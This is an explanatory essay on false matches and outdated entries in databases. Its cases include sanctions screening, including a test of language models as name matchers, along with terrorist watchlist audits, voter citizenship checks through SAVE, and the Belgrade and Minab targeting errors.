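Someone usually complains about a false match, but a missed match triggers no alert, so nobody reviews it and the payment goes through.

Apple had worked with SIS, a Slovenian app developer, since 2008. On 24 February 2015, OFAC put SIS and its owner on its sanctions list over drug trafficking. Apple checked the new names against its developer accounts the same day, so it was using the current list. But Apple's records had the company as "SIS DOO", while the list had "SIS d.o.o." (d.o.o. is the Slovenian equivalent of Ltd). According to OFAC, Apple later blamed its screening tool for failing to match the two. The tool missed the company for nearly two years, FreightWaves reported, and Apple kept doing business with SIS until May 2017. Apple made 47 payments to SIS, according to McGinnis Lochridge's *Denied Party Screening Software Lapse*, and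 settled with OFAC in 2019 for $466,912.

Two names this similar can fail to match if the software treats capital letters, small letters and full stops as different characters. Turning "SIS DOO" into "SIS d.o.o." then takes six edits. The longer name has ten characters, so the score is 40, well below any sensible threshold. If the software ignores full stops and capitalisation, the names are identical and score 100. Apple's tool may have worked differently, but standardising the names would have solved the problem.

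OFAC had also published SIS's address, registration number and tax number. If Apple had either number on file, searching for it would have found the company regardless of spelling. TransUnion's software matched names too loosely and Apple's too strictly, but both companies relied on names when the list included better evidence.

A later Apple case involved another sanctioned developer, the Russian company Okko. In March 2026 the UK's sanctions office fined one of Apple's Irish subsidiaries £390,000 over two payments made to Okko in 2022. The payments totalled about £635,000, according to Crowell & Moring's *OFSI Imposes £390,000 Penalty on Apple Subsidiary for Russian Sanctions Breaches* (2026).

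### Language models in sanctions screening

Allen and Hatfield, of the Federal Reserve Board, tested whether language models would make fewer of both kinds of error. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists as of March 2025 and paired each with four other strings, which made 2,756 comparisons for each model. One string was identical and one was a random name or address from the data. GPT-4o suggested the other two, which were harder, and the researchers reviewed them. For "Mellat Insurance Company", the harder true match was "Mellat Ins. Co." and the lookalike was "Mellot Insurance Corp."

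Eight other models, one larger and one smaller from each of Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon, then scored every pair from 0 to 100. The strongest conventional method was a weighted ratio, which chooses among several fuzzy matching methods based on the lengths of the strings. Allen and Hatfield standardised the text first to improve its performance.

| Compared with the weighted ratio | Larger models | Smaller models |
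|---|---|---|
| False matches | 92% fewer | 80% fewer |
| True matches found | 11% more | 11% more |

These figures are averages over thresholds from 80 to 95. The models find more true matches partly because they treat "Ltd" and "Limited" as the same, which a simple rule can also do. On the original text, they found about 40% more true matches than the ordinary fuzzy methods, but after standardisation the gap shrank to about 17%. Their advantage in avoiding false matches hardly changed.

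The models' scores were mostly close to 0 or 100, so moving the threshold made little difference. Allen and Hatfield see this as a strength, and it does make choosing a threshold easier. But a clerk who reviews only the doubtful cases would have few middling scores to identify them by, and couldn't tell from a score of 98 whether the model was right or wrong.

In the bank example, a 92% reduction would cut false alerts from 1,000 to 80, and about one alert in nine would be correct. I am cautious about expecting this in practice.

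GPT-4o invented the lookalikes that produced the test's false matches, whereas Ramirez had exactly the same first and last name as the men on the list. The test always counted identical strings as a true match. The models were given only a name or only an address, so none could have distinguished two organisations with the same name.

The test was easier than real screening in other ways too. It left out the names of individuals, which people spell in many ways when transcribing them from other alphabets. It covered ten countries, mostly in western Europe and the English-speaking world, although Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are the most common original languages on OFAC's lists. It also left out changes over time, such as a company moving or changing its name after OFAC listed it.

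Speed is another obstacle. The larger models took about three minutes on average for 400 comparisons, and the fuzzy methods took about seven thousandths of a second. At that pace, checking one payment against 10,000 list entries one by one would take a language model about 75 minutes. Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, in which cheap methods settle the easy cases:

1. If the two strings are identical, the score is 100.
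2. If the weighted ratio is below 45, the score is 0, and if it is above 98, the score is 100.
3. A language model scores everything else.

The cascade cut the average time for the larger models by 45% with almost no change in accuracy. The researchers chose the limits of 45 and 98 using results from their own data, so a bank with different customers might lose more accuracy. The cascade would also give a case like that of Ramirez a score of 100 without using the language model, so a bank would still need to compare birth dates or other details afterwards.

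Smith and colleagues' test on OpenSanctions data, described earlier, comes closer to that task because its records include details such as identity numbers and fathers' names. In *How LLMs are changing screening* (2026), OpenSanctions argues that people identify each other through stories more than through numbers. Friends asked which Stephen they mean will mention his school or a former girlfriend, not his tax number. Language models can use such descriptions, and OpenSanctions is already changing what data it collects as a result. Some details, such as the school Stephen attended, will stay true, but others can go out of date. If he changes employer, a model using an old description could reject the right man.

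### Entries that should have come off the list

The best evidence on outdated entries comes from audits of the US terrorist watchlist.

The US government created its terrorist watchlist in March 2004 by merging the lists of several agencies, according to *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General. The FBI's Terrorist Screening Center manages the list, and other agencies contact the center when a traveller or driver seems to match an entry.

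Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies referred tens of thousands of possible matches to the centre, and about half were misidentifications, according to the GAO report as quoted in JURIST's *GAO report highlights terrorism watch list errors* (2006). That accuracy is far better than one correct alert in a hundred, but the figure covers only the cases that reached the centre. GAO did not know how many people airlines and front-line officers had misidentified in total. It thought the number might be substantial, though small compared with the hundreds of millions of people screened each year.

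The Inspector General reported in June 2005 that the centre had not ensured that its data were complete and accurate, according to the office's *Follow-up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center*. Route Fifty reported in *Watch list hobbled by data errors* (2007) that one database the centre received in its early days had no field for a person's sex.

The follow-up audit came out in September 2007, when the list had more than three-quarters of a million names and was growing by 20,000 a month. The Washington Times (2007) reported that more than a third of the records the auditors examined contained inaccurate or inconsistent information, and that the list had more than 6,000 duplicate records. As with Orrin's two supplier entries, an official could correct one duplicate while the other continued to cause alerts.

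The centre's staff also found eight people missing from the list when they checked 564 records by hand, according to Route Fifty. Two components of the database no longer matched, and staff began comparing them every day. The Inspector General told the Senate in October 2007 that the centre had set up a complaints office and added staff to check data, but that its data were still incomplete and not fully accurate.

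The next two audits examined the agencies that supply the centre's information. The centre depends on them to tell it about changes, and much of its information comes from FBI investigations. The Inspector General's *Audit of the Department of Justice Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Processes* (2008) examined how the department's agencies put names forward. According to the passage quoted in JURIST's *FBI submitted inaccurate data to terrorist watch list* (2008), the FBI did not always send updates when it learned something new about a person, and did not always remove entries when it should have. The Los Angeles Times reported that, as a result, many innocent people stayed on the list long after investigators had cleared them.

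The 2009 audit measured these delays in a sample of 216 terrorism investigations from 2006 to the first half of 2008:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Investigations whose subjects the FBI failed to put forward for the list | 15% |
| Cases needing a change to an entry in which the FBI did not make it | 67% |
| Closed cases in which the FBI failed to remove the subject | 8% |
| Cases in which the FBI removed the subject late | 72% |

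The first figure comes from the Inspector General's summary, the next two from Courthouse News (2009) and Newsday, and the last from a senator's statement in The Washington Times. Removal took 60 days on average, according to the Charity & Security Network (2009), and one person stayed on the list for five years too long.

The FBI eventually removed most people whose cases had closed, so the more common failure was not updating entries that stayed on the list. The watchlist did not update automatically when a case closed or a new fact emerged. Somebody had to submit the change, and in two-thirds of the cases that needed one, nobody did. The sample is small and more than 15 years old, so these figures may not describe the list today.

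In the same audit, the Inspector General looked at 68,669 entries on the list in February 2008 and found a problem with 35% of them, or about 24,000. Courthouse News describes these entries as based on outdated information, while Newsday describes them as tied to cases that the FBI did not classify as terrorism. An officer who looked up the case behind an entry would often not have found a current terrorism investigation. But a person whose entry is tied to the wrong kind of case may still be dangerous, so the figure doesn't mean that 24,000 innocent people were on the list.

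Some of this improved. A later audit, published in 2014, found no terrorism suspects whom the FBI had failed to put forward for the watchlist, according to Courthouse News. But it also made 12 recommendations and criticised inconsistent instructions to FBI agents.

The list is now larger. In a report published on 23 January 2025, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, counted more than one million people on it, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The board also recommended ways to improve the list's integrity. The Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorist Watchlist* cites media reports of about two million identities at the end of 2023. The centre does not publish a total, so it is hard for outsiders to work out an error rate. The board has since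 lost all but one of its members, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

### A form filled in the wrong way round

A watchlist entry can also be wrong from the start. In 2004, Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian citizen, was working on a doctorate in construction engineering at Stanford University when an FBI agent, Kelley, filled in a form to put her on certain watchlists. According to a Just Security article by one of Ibrahim's expert witnesses, the form asked agents to tick the lists a person should not be on. Kelley instead ticked the ones she was meant to be on, and so put her on the no-fly list by mistake.

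Other agencies then copied the mistaken entry into their own databases, and it led the government to revoke Ibrahim's visa and keep her out of the United States, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. She sued in January 2006, and the case, *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, went to trial in December 2013. The following month, about ten years after the form was filled out, Judge William Alsup ruled that she was not a threat to national security and never had been.

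The entry was about Ibrahim and had never been true, so this was neither a false match nor an outdated record. Comparing one agency's database with another's would not have exposed the mistake, because both got it from the same form. An official would have had to ask Kelley what he meant, or look at the evidence he had when he filled in the form. A visa officer who saw the same information about Ibrahim in several government systems could easily have mistaken them for independent sources.

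Judge Alsup called the 2004 entry a "plain, old-fashioned, monumental error" (Papers, Please!, 2014). He ordered the government to correct the entry in every watchlist and database it had reached, and to certify the correction.

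## Citizenship, warrant and death records that lag behind events

Sanctions and watchlist checks often go wrong because many people share a name. Driver licence and Social Security files give each person a number, which prevents most false matches, but an entry under the right number can still be ten years out of date. American election officials have run into this problem several times when looking for noncitizens among registered voters.

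### Texas compares its voters with driver licence files

In January 2019 the Texas secretary of state, David Whitley, questioned the citizenship of about 95,000 registered voters. His office had compared the voter roll with files from the Department of Public Safety, which issues driver licences, and picked out people whose files showed they were not citizens when they applied. The state claimed that 58,000 of them had voted at least once since 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Texas settles lawsuit over bungled search for illegal votes* (2019). Courthouse News reported that Whitley referred names to the attorney general for possible prosecution. In Texas, a noncitizen who votes can go to prison for up to 20 years.

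The licence entries may well have been right on the day DPS made them. But a licence lasts several years, and Texans don't have to tell DPS if they become citizens before renewing it, as The Texas Tribune (2019) explained. Suppose a woman gets a licence in 2014 by showing her green card, which proves permanent residence. She becomes a citizen in 2016 and registers to vote in 2017. Whitley's method flags her in 2019, even though both records are hers and she has broken no rule.

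One naturalised voter, Chaparro, had 30 days to prove his citizenship or lose his registration. The Texas Tribune reported that Smith County then agreed to stop reviewing the 297 names on its list. The Hill's *Texas settles lawsuit over ‘noncitizen voter’ advisory, will rescind measure* reported that a federal judge called the review a "mess". In April, Texas withdrew the list to settle the lawsuits. ProPublica and The Texas Tribune later reported that the state had misidentified thousands of citizens, but gave no exact figure.

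Under the settlement, Texas may flag only voters who registered to vote and later gave DPS evidence that they were not citizens, according to The Texas Tribune. The state can apply this rule by comparing two dates it already has. The woman in the example showed her green card three years before she registered, so she could have become a citizen in between, and the state may not flag her. If she had registered first and shown the green card later, she would have been on the roll while she was still a noncitizen.

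The rule will miss a noncitizen who shows a green card in 2014 and registers illegally in 2017. Florida's experience suggests there are few such people. In 2012 its officials drew up a list of about 180,000 possible noncitizens and cut it to 2,600, then 198, then 85, according to PolitiFact. The original list included a Brooklyn-born veteran of the Second World War.

### SAVE and the Social Security file

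States now have a federal tool for the same job, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) system. It belongs to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress created it in 1986 to check the status of immigrants who applied for public benefits. Election offices rarely used it because each search cost money, covered one person and required a DHS immigration number, which the offices seldom had.

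In 2025 DHS dropped the fees, let states upload whole lists and connected SAVE to Social Security records. By May 2026, states had run at least 67 million voter registrations through it, according to AP's *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (2026). Court papers describe how a search works:

1. The state uploads each voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number.
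2. The Social Security Administration (SSA) looks for a match in its master file. It returns a citizenship code and an indicator of whether the person has died.
3. If the file lists the voter as a citizen, the search ends.
4. If it does not, and either the state or SSA has the voter's immigration number, SAVE searches 16 more federal systems. An analyst then reviews any case that remains unresolved.
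5. If nobody has the immigration number, the automatic search ends. The state has to find the number or ask the voter for proof of citizenship.

The citizenship code is the weak point because many immigrants get a Social Security number years before they become citizens. Sooknanan (2026) noted in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* that they don't have to report the change until they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. An outdated code does little harm within Social Security, because naturalisation doesn't necessarily affect a person's benefits. But SSA warned that the information "may not be current" for other purposes, according to the D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). One naturalised voter in Virginia tried and failed to get their entry updated before the November 2025 elections.

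DHS handles naturalisation, so its files have some of the best citizenship data. But a USCIS official told Missouri that SAVE could not search those files without an immigration number, which staff cannot always find. As with Orrin Valve's move to Bradford, the correct information exists but doesn't reach the system that needs it.

### What counties found when they checked

ProPublica and The Texas Tribune collected results from counties in Texas and Missouri:

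| County | Voters flagged | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| St. Louis County, Missouri | 691 | 133 left on a revised list |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | 33 left on a revised list |
| Travis County, Texas | 97 | 11 had already proved their citizenship to DPS |
| Denton County, Texas | 84 | 12 proved their citizenship, 14 had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and 58 remained unresolved |
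| Moore County, Texas | 11 | 6 were eligible to vote |

In Boone County, the second person on the list of flagged voters had registered at his naturalisation ceremony, and his form had the initials of the county employee who helped him. Missouri had told counties to temporarily block flagged voters from voting while the state checked the results. The lists shrank in January 2026, after SAVE gained access to passport data, which is more up to date for some citizens born abroad. Missouri had searched only about 6,000 voters it already had reason to doubt. That group probably included many naturalised citizens, so its error rate may be higher than for a whole voter roll.

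The share of flagged voters who are citizens is hard to calculate when some do not reply. In Denton County, the 12 proven citizens are 14% of everyone flagged but 46% of the 26 people whose status the county could establish. The 14% figure treats every voter who did not reply as a noncitizen, while the 46% figure assumes that these voters resemble those whose status is known. Across 97 Texas counties that had checked licence records or written to voters, more than 5% of the people flagged were citizens, but missing replies make this figure uncertain too.

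A later study by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, found that 22% of flagged people in its data were citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters, report finds 1 in 5* (2026). The study had detailed data from four jurisdictions. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reported the study's conclusion that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen.

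Both conclusions make sense given the number of voters. Seven states with about 35 million registered voters reported roughly 4,200 flags. If 22% of those were wrong, SAVE misidentified about 900 citizens, or one in 38,000 voters. Most Americans are citizens from birth, so an old record of their citizenship is still correct. The errors fall mainly on people born abroad, so a naturalised citizen's risk is much higher.

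### The government's reply

The federal government defended SAVE before the Supreme Court in September 2026. Sauer (2026) argued in *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* that SAVE never definitively reports that a person is not a citizen, only that it cannot confirm citizenship. Sauer added that states are responsible for any lost registration because they decide what to do next. Brian Broderick, who leads the USCIS division that runs SAVE, made the same argument to ProPublica and The Texas Tribune, but accepted that it can't always find the latest information on people born abroad.

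The formal instructions support this account, since they direct officials to contact the voter for proof. Elsewhere, the government treats a result as more than a missing confirmation. SAVE can return "Lawful Permanent Resident", meaning the person is not a citizen. Broderick has said that DHS receives the names of flagged voters for possible criminal investigation. DHS counted 2,549 "noncitizen registrants" in Georgia, according to the Georgia State Election Board's *DHS Report* (2026). Most of them had applied to register but were never on the voter roll, according to Groves's *Most ‘noncitizen voters’ DHS found in Georgia were never voters at all* (2026).

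USCIS told Congress that its staff verified records correctly in 98% of manual reviews in 2025, down from 99% in 2024, according to The Washington Times (2026). This is consistent with the 22% figure because the 98% covers only cases that reach an analyst, and the search for a naturalised voter without an immigration number can end before then.

The court cases have mostly been about privacy and legal authority. Judge Sooknanan struck down the expanded system in June 2026 without deciding whether its data met the accuracy standard in federal privacy law. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling, but on 25 September the Supreme Court allowed states to use the system again, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026).

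### An unreliable source becomes the correction

In 2025 Texas ran its roll of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship, which flagged 2,724 as possible noncitizens. The state sent those names to the counties without first checking Department of Public Safety (DPS) files. Counties that asked DPS often found that a flagged voter had already shown proof of citizenship there. At least 218 of the flagged voters had registered at DPS, which should have kept their proof, according to The Texas Tribune. The state later asked DPS to check all 2,724, The Fulcrum reported. By then some counties had cancelled registrations, and nobody had an exact count of how many belonged to citizens, according to The Texas Tribune.

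DPS files produced the errors in 2019 and exposed them in 2025 because officials used a different fact from the files each time. A noncitizen can become a citizen at any time, so a 2014 entry of "not a citizen" is weak evidence in 2019. People rarely lose citizenship, so a passport that DPS copied in 2014 is still good evidence in 2025. An official who rates whole databases as reliable or unreliable will miss this difference.

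### A warrant that a court had recalled

In July 2004, an officer in Coffee County, Alabama, asked whether there was an arrest warrant for Bennie Dean Herring. Coffee County had none, but the sheriff's database in neighbouring Dale County listed one for failing to appear in court. Officers arrested Herring, searched him and his truck, and found methamphetamine and a pistol.

The officer had asked Dale County to fax the warrant. When the clerk there could not find the paper copy, she phoned the court and learned that it had recalled the warrant five months earlier. Nobody had passed on the recall or updated the database, as they should have. The clerk reported the error within about 15 minutes, but Herring was already under arrest.

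In *Herring v. United States* (Roberts, 2009), both sides agreed that the arrest had violated Herring's constitutional rights but disagreed about whether prosecutors could still use the drugs and the gun. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they could. Courts exclude such evidence to deter police misconduct, and Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that excluding it over one careless record-keeping error would deter too little to justify letting a guilty person go free. He would have taken a different view if the police had been reckless in maintaining the warrant system or had knowingly made false entries.

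Roberts also relied on the lack of evidence that errors in Dale County were common. Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the sheriff's department did not routinely check the database for accuracy. The court clerk's office was in the basement of the same building, but the two sets of records had no electronic link. She argued that excluding the evidence would give the police a reason to keep better records. Her point about checking seems right, because a department that never compares its warrants with the court's will find a stale one only when an officer tries to use it. The case is therefore evidence of one wrongful arrest, but not of how often they happened.

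### Living people in the death records

Social Security's death records list some living people as dead, but more often they are out of date because a death was never recorded. In 2023 SSA's inspector general counted about 18.9 million people born in 1920 or earlier who had no date of death on file. Almost none of them were receiving benefits, so SSA was losing little money, but a bank or employer that used the file to check an identity could still accept a dead person's number as a living person's.

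The opposite error, recording a living person as dead, does more harm to the person concerned. It usually happens because someone reports a death under the wrong Social Security number, sometimes by mistyping one digit. The resulting record is a false match and was never true of that person. SSA's inspector general reported in 2011 that the agency had published the details of 36,657 living people in its death file between May 2007 and April 2010, or about 12,000 a year. SSA said in 2025 that fewer than one in 300 of the death reports it receives are wrong. It receives more than three million reports a year, so up to about 10,000 of them could be wrong.

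When SSA records a living person as dead, it stops their benefits. Banks and credit agencies also use the death data, so the person may have an account frozen or a loan application refused, and has to prove to each organisation that they are alive.

SAVE also passes this information to election officials. By June 2026 it had identified 42,776 registered voters in Georgia as dead, according to the Georgia State Election Board, whose summary gives no error rate. If one entry in 300 were wrong, about 140 of those voters would be alive. The real share of errors could be higher, because Georgia also uses its own death records to remove voters who have died, while living voters wrongly listed as dead stay on the rolls. When the Social Security file lists a voter as dead, SAVE does not check the other federal systems.

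### Two registrations and one vote

A voter who moves from Iowa to Kansas often stays on the Iowa roll for years. The Interstate Voter Registration Crosscheck, a programme run by Kansas, compared states' rolls to find such people and listed every pair of registrations with the same first name, last name and date of birth. One suggested response was to cancel the registration with the earlier date.

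But many matching pairs of registrations belong to two different people. If two states each have 500 voters called John Smith, there are 250,000 ways to pair them across the border. Voters aged 18 to 77 have about 22,000 possible dates of birth, so around 11 of those pairs will share a date of birth by coincidence. The rule about registration dates then cancels the valid registration of whichever John Smith signed up first.

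In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel and co-authors estimated that about one in 4,000 voters cast two ballots in the 2012 presidential election, and perhaps fewer, because poll workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. For a group of states that shared parts of Social Security numbers, they could also tell which pairs of registrations belonged to one person. Cancelling the earlier registration would have obstructed about 300 legitimate votes for every double vote it prevented.

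The registration dates in Crosscheck were accurate, but they could not show whether two registrations belonged to the same person, so officials had to establish that first. Under the Texas settlement, officials could rely on the order of two dates because the licence record and the voter registration were already linked to one person.

### Notice to the person and checks against another source

These errors came to light in different ways, often after somebody had acted on them:

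| Record | What exposed the error | What had already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Texas licence files, 2019 | Objections from voters and civil rights groups | Some voters had received deadlines to prove citizenship |
| SAVE in Missouri | Registration forms and passport data | Some counties had suspended voters |
| SAVE in Texas | DPS files and replies from voters | Some counties had cancelled registrations |
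| Herring's warrant | A missing paper copy and a call to the court | Arrest and search |
| Living people recorded as dead | Often the person, after payments stopped | Loss of benefits or banking |
| Crosscheck pairs | Parts of Social Security numbers | Varied by state |

Writing to the person is useful because they know the answer even if no database contains it. According to The Washington Times, USCIS says that some of its most common mistakes involve people who automatically became citizens as children, through a parent, and never updated their records. A search of more government files may find only an old green card for them.

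A letter asking a voter to prove citizenship works only if it arrives and the voter answers. Denton County's elections administrator followed state instructions and removed everyone who missed the deadline from the voter rolls, but told ProPublica and The Texas Tribune that he suspected most of them were citizens. Some letters may have gone to old addresses, and some voters may have had trouble finding their naturalisation certificates. If an organisation treats silence as confirmation, an outdated address can lead it to act on another outdated record.

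Checking a second source does not depend on people replying to a letter, and it can settle hundreds of cases at once, as passport data did in St. Louis County. The source must hold evidence from after the change, and neither database can have copied the fact from the other. Officials can also check it before they write to anyone. If Texas had sent its 2,724 names to DPS first, some citizens would not have received the letter, and the counties would have had fewer people to contact.

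## Outdated entries in military targeting databases

Armed forces keep records of buildings they might attack, and a building's owner or purpose can change long before anyone plans a strike. In May 1999 a US aircrew bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its orders identified the building as a Yugoslav military supply office. On 28 February 2026 missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. According to press reports, a US database still listed the school as part of a naval base.

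The Belgrade case is well documented because the officials responsible testified in public within three months. Most of what we know about Minab comes from unnamed officials, and the Pentagon was still withholding its own report in October 2026.

### From a building to a target

Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, described the US targeting process to Congress as deputy secretary of defence. It had four stages:

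1. Guidance. The president and senior advisers decide the aims and limits of the war, and commanders turn these into instructions.
2. Development. Analysts in Washington or at a field headquarters propose a target, find its location and assemble a file on it, known as a target folder.
3. Approval. Senior officers compare the folder with the guidance. They ask whether the target is legitimate, what its destruction would achieve and how to limit other damage.
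4. Execution. The forces carry out the strike.

The officers in the third stage did not normally question the building's location. They assumed that the analysts in the second stage had located it correctly.

The main steps seem similar today to those in 1999. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, interviewed former military leaders for the news site Semafor, who thought the Minab site would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of such targets that has grown over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Human reviewers recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) adds that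 humans select every target, in line with Defense Department policy.

Planners also use a no-strike list of places they must not hit, such as embassies, hospitals, schools and places of worship. Staff compare a proposed target's coordinates with the list, but this check works only for places entered at the right coordinates. If a hospital is missing from the list, the check finds nothing, just as it would for an empty field.

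### MIDB and its planned replacement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which stores intelligence on other countries' armed forces and infrastructure. GAO's *Defense Intelligence* (2020) reports that MIDB is more than 20 years old and lacks the capacity for all the information its users need. People have to update most of it by hand. Hundreds of other military systems connect to MIDB, including the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a set of programs that support targeting, so one outdated entry can reach many users.

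GAO distinguishes between producing official records and contributing evidence for them, although one organisation can do both. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, contributes evidence. MIDB's rules allow only certain organisations to change records in each subject area. An analyst who notices that a barracks has become a clinic may therefore have to persuade another organisation to update the record.

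In 2018, DIA began work on a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). It wants MARS to load data automatically, follow forces as they move and include publicly available information, which MIDB does not contain. It also intends to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update a record. GAO warned that it was unclear how DIA would check the quality of these records in good time. Letting more people edit the database speeds up true corrections but also lets in more mistakes, which other systems may copy, as other agencies copied the mistaken watchlist entry about Rahinah Ibrahim.

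In May 2020 DIA released the infrastructure part of MARS, the first of five planned parts. The old system, MIDB, was to run alongside MARS for several years with only limited improvements. Other systems also have to be connected to MARS. The Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to use all of MARS's planned features would cost $155 million.

GAO's one recommendation was that DIA properly plan how to consult the system's users. DIA issued a plan in June 2021, and GAO closed the recommendation. It is unclear how far MARS has replaced MIDB since then, or which of the two held the Minab entry in February 2026.

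### How the wrong building was located in Belgrade

In March 1999 US intelligence officers began to consider bombing the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which supported the Yugoslav military. They had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but a bomb needs coordinates. Tenet (1999), in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, told Congress how an officer had worked them out. (George Tenet was the director of the CIA, which had proposed the target.)

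In mid-April the officer consulted two local commercial maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of them showed the directorate. The officer then estimated its position by intersection and resection, techniques soldiers learn for finding an unknown position on a map from known ones. These techniques give only a rough location, which can be enough for someone on foot but not for aiming a bomb. The officer chose the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the real headquarters, believing it was the directorate.

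In record linkage terms, this was a false match. The directorate was a real target and its address was apparently correct, but the officer linked both to another organisation's building.

Staff then entered the coordinates in several databases to check for off-limits sites nearby. According to Tenet, they would have caught the mistake if the databases had shown the embassy in the right place. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and every database that listed it still gave the old site, about four miles away. Satellite images didn't help because the building had no visible flags or seals.

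The embassy's new address was not secret. US officials had visited the embassy several times since the move. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but the report was mainly about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. Some maps showed the new site, but others did not, including some that the Yugoslav government had produced after 1996.

Tenet explained that the databases existed to catalogue targets, so embassies received little attention. Agencies also saw database upkeep as unrewarding and often cut it first when resources were short. He thought critics made too much of the outdated 1997 map, since any city map is out of date the day after publication, and he said it was impossible to keep databases current for cities around the world. That is probably true of cities in general, but NATO was bombing one particular capital, and nobody asked the Americans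 who had visited the embassy for its location.

### Why the reviews passed it

The proposed target was discussed at three CIA meetings, and nobody at them asked how the officer had found the building. The folder contained no warning about the location, so reviewers at the military's European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate. They checked the coordinates on the target's data sheet against a database, but an analyst at the government's mapping agency had entered those coordinates in the database for this same target. Tenet called this process circular. All these reviewers could have been careful and still approved the target, because none of them had evidence from outside the folder and the databases.

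One intelligence officer doubted the target's location. He had no responsibility for the target and heard about it by chance, but he remembered seeing information a few years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer in Naples who was handling the target. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he left for a training course without passing it on.

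When he returned on Friday afternoon, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. He couldn't reach the officer he had spoken to earlier, and by the time he reached another one, the aircraft was on its way. The officers in Europe understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate site. Nobody in the conversation knew it was an embassy. The bombing killed three Chinese journalists.

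Porter Goss, who chaired the congressional committee, said that its interviews with both sides suggested a simple misunderstanding. The officer doubted one building but could not say what else it was, which is a weak basis for turning an aircraft back. He would have had a much better chance of stopping the strike if he had been able to record his doubt in the folder on Tuesday.

Hamre believed that senior officers would have questioned the location if the folder had described how the analyst found it. He suggested that future folders include the method, with a higher standard for city offices than for sites such as oil refineries, which are easy to recognise in a picture. Tenet announced quicker procedures for critical database updates. Government agencies would also report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and in future wars the US would ask other governments where their buildings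 were.

Those last two measures work well for embassies, because diplomats know where embassies are, but they help much less with a school in a provincial Iranian town.

### A naval base with a school inside it

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. These are the main events before the strike, with the type of evidence for each:

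| Date | Reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The school and the base are in one compound | Satellite images |
| 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite images |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the change in a tool with no link to the target database | Unnamed sources |
| Later | Reviewers look at the site several times, and nobody corrects the entry | Unnamed sources |
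| Shortly before the war | Commanders receive warnings that the intelligence needs checking again | Three unnamed sources |
| 28 February 2026 | Missiles hit the school at about 10:45 a.m. | The provincial governor, for the time |

The images appear in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays a CNN report. The entry for the compound was therefore at least ten years out of date when the war began.

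The 2019 note is the most telling detail because someone in US intelligence had apparently seen the change. The Decoder credits the story to the Los Angeles Times, while Шафирко (2026), in *Bloomberg узнало об ошибках США перед ударом по школе в Иране*, on a Russian state news site, credits it to Bloomberg. These are probably versions of one report and shouldn't count as two confirmations. In both accounts, the analyst recorded the change in a digital intelligence tool that did not feed the official database, and the information never reached commanders. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official database. One of CNN's sources also said that a separate surveillance tool had detected the changes but the findings did not reach the database, which may refer to the same episode.

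According to GAO, people have to enter changes to MIDB by hand, and only some of them have permission. This could explain why a note might not lead to a correction, but it is not known whether either requirement stopped this correction.

Senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in July that officials had repeatedly "revalidated" the school as a military target after the analyst raised a concern about it in 2019 (Kaine, 2026). He relied on public reporting for the 2019 concern. If the officials had no new evidence, they only gave the entry a later review date, as the manufacturer's employee did by ticking "no change" on Orrin Valve's ownership. Kaine asked what formal procedure an analyst has for reporting a concern about a target and what happens to the target afterwards, and he requested answers by 14 August.

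The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, according to The Decoder. That would date it to about 2019, some three years after the fence appeared. If so, the pictures probably already showed the fence, and their age cannot be the whole explanation. Albergotti points out that reviewers who didn't compare pictures from different years had little reason to doubt that the area was military. In a single picture, a walled building next to a naval base looks like part of the base, and reviewers would need an older picture to see that the wall is new.

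The change may also have been awkward to record. If the entry covered the whole compound, correcting it meant redrawing the military site's boundary and creating a separate record for the school, rather than just replacing an old value with a new one.

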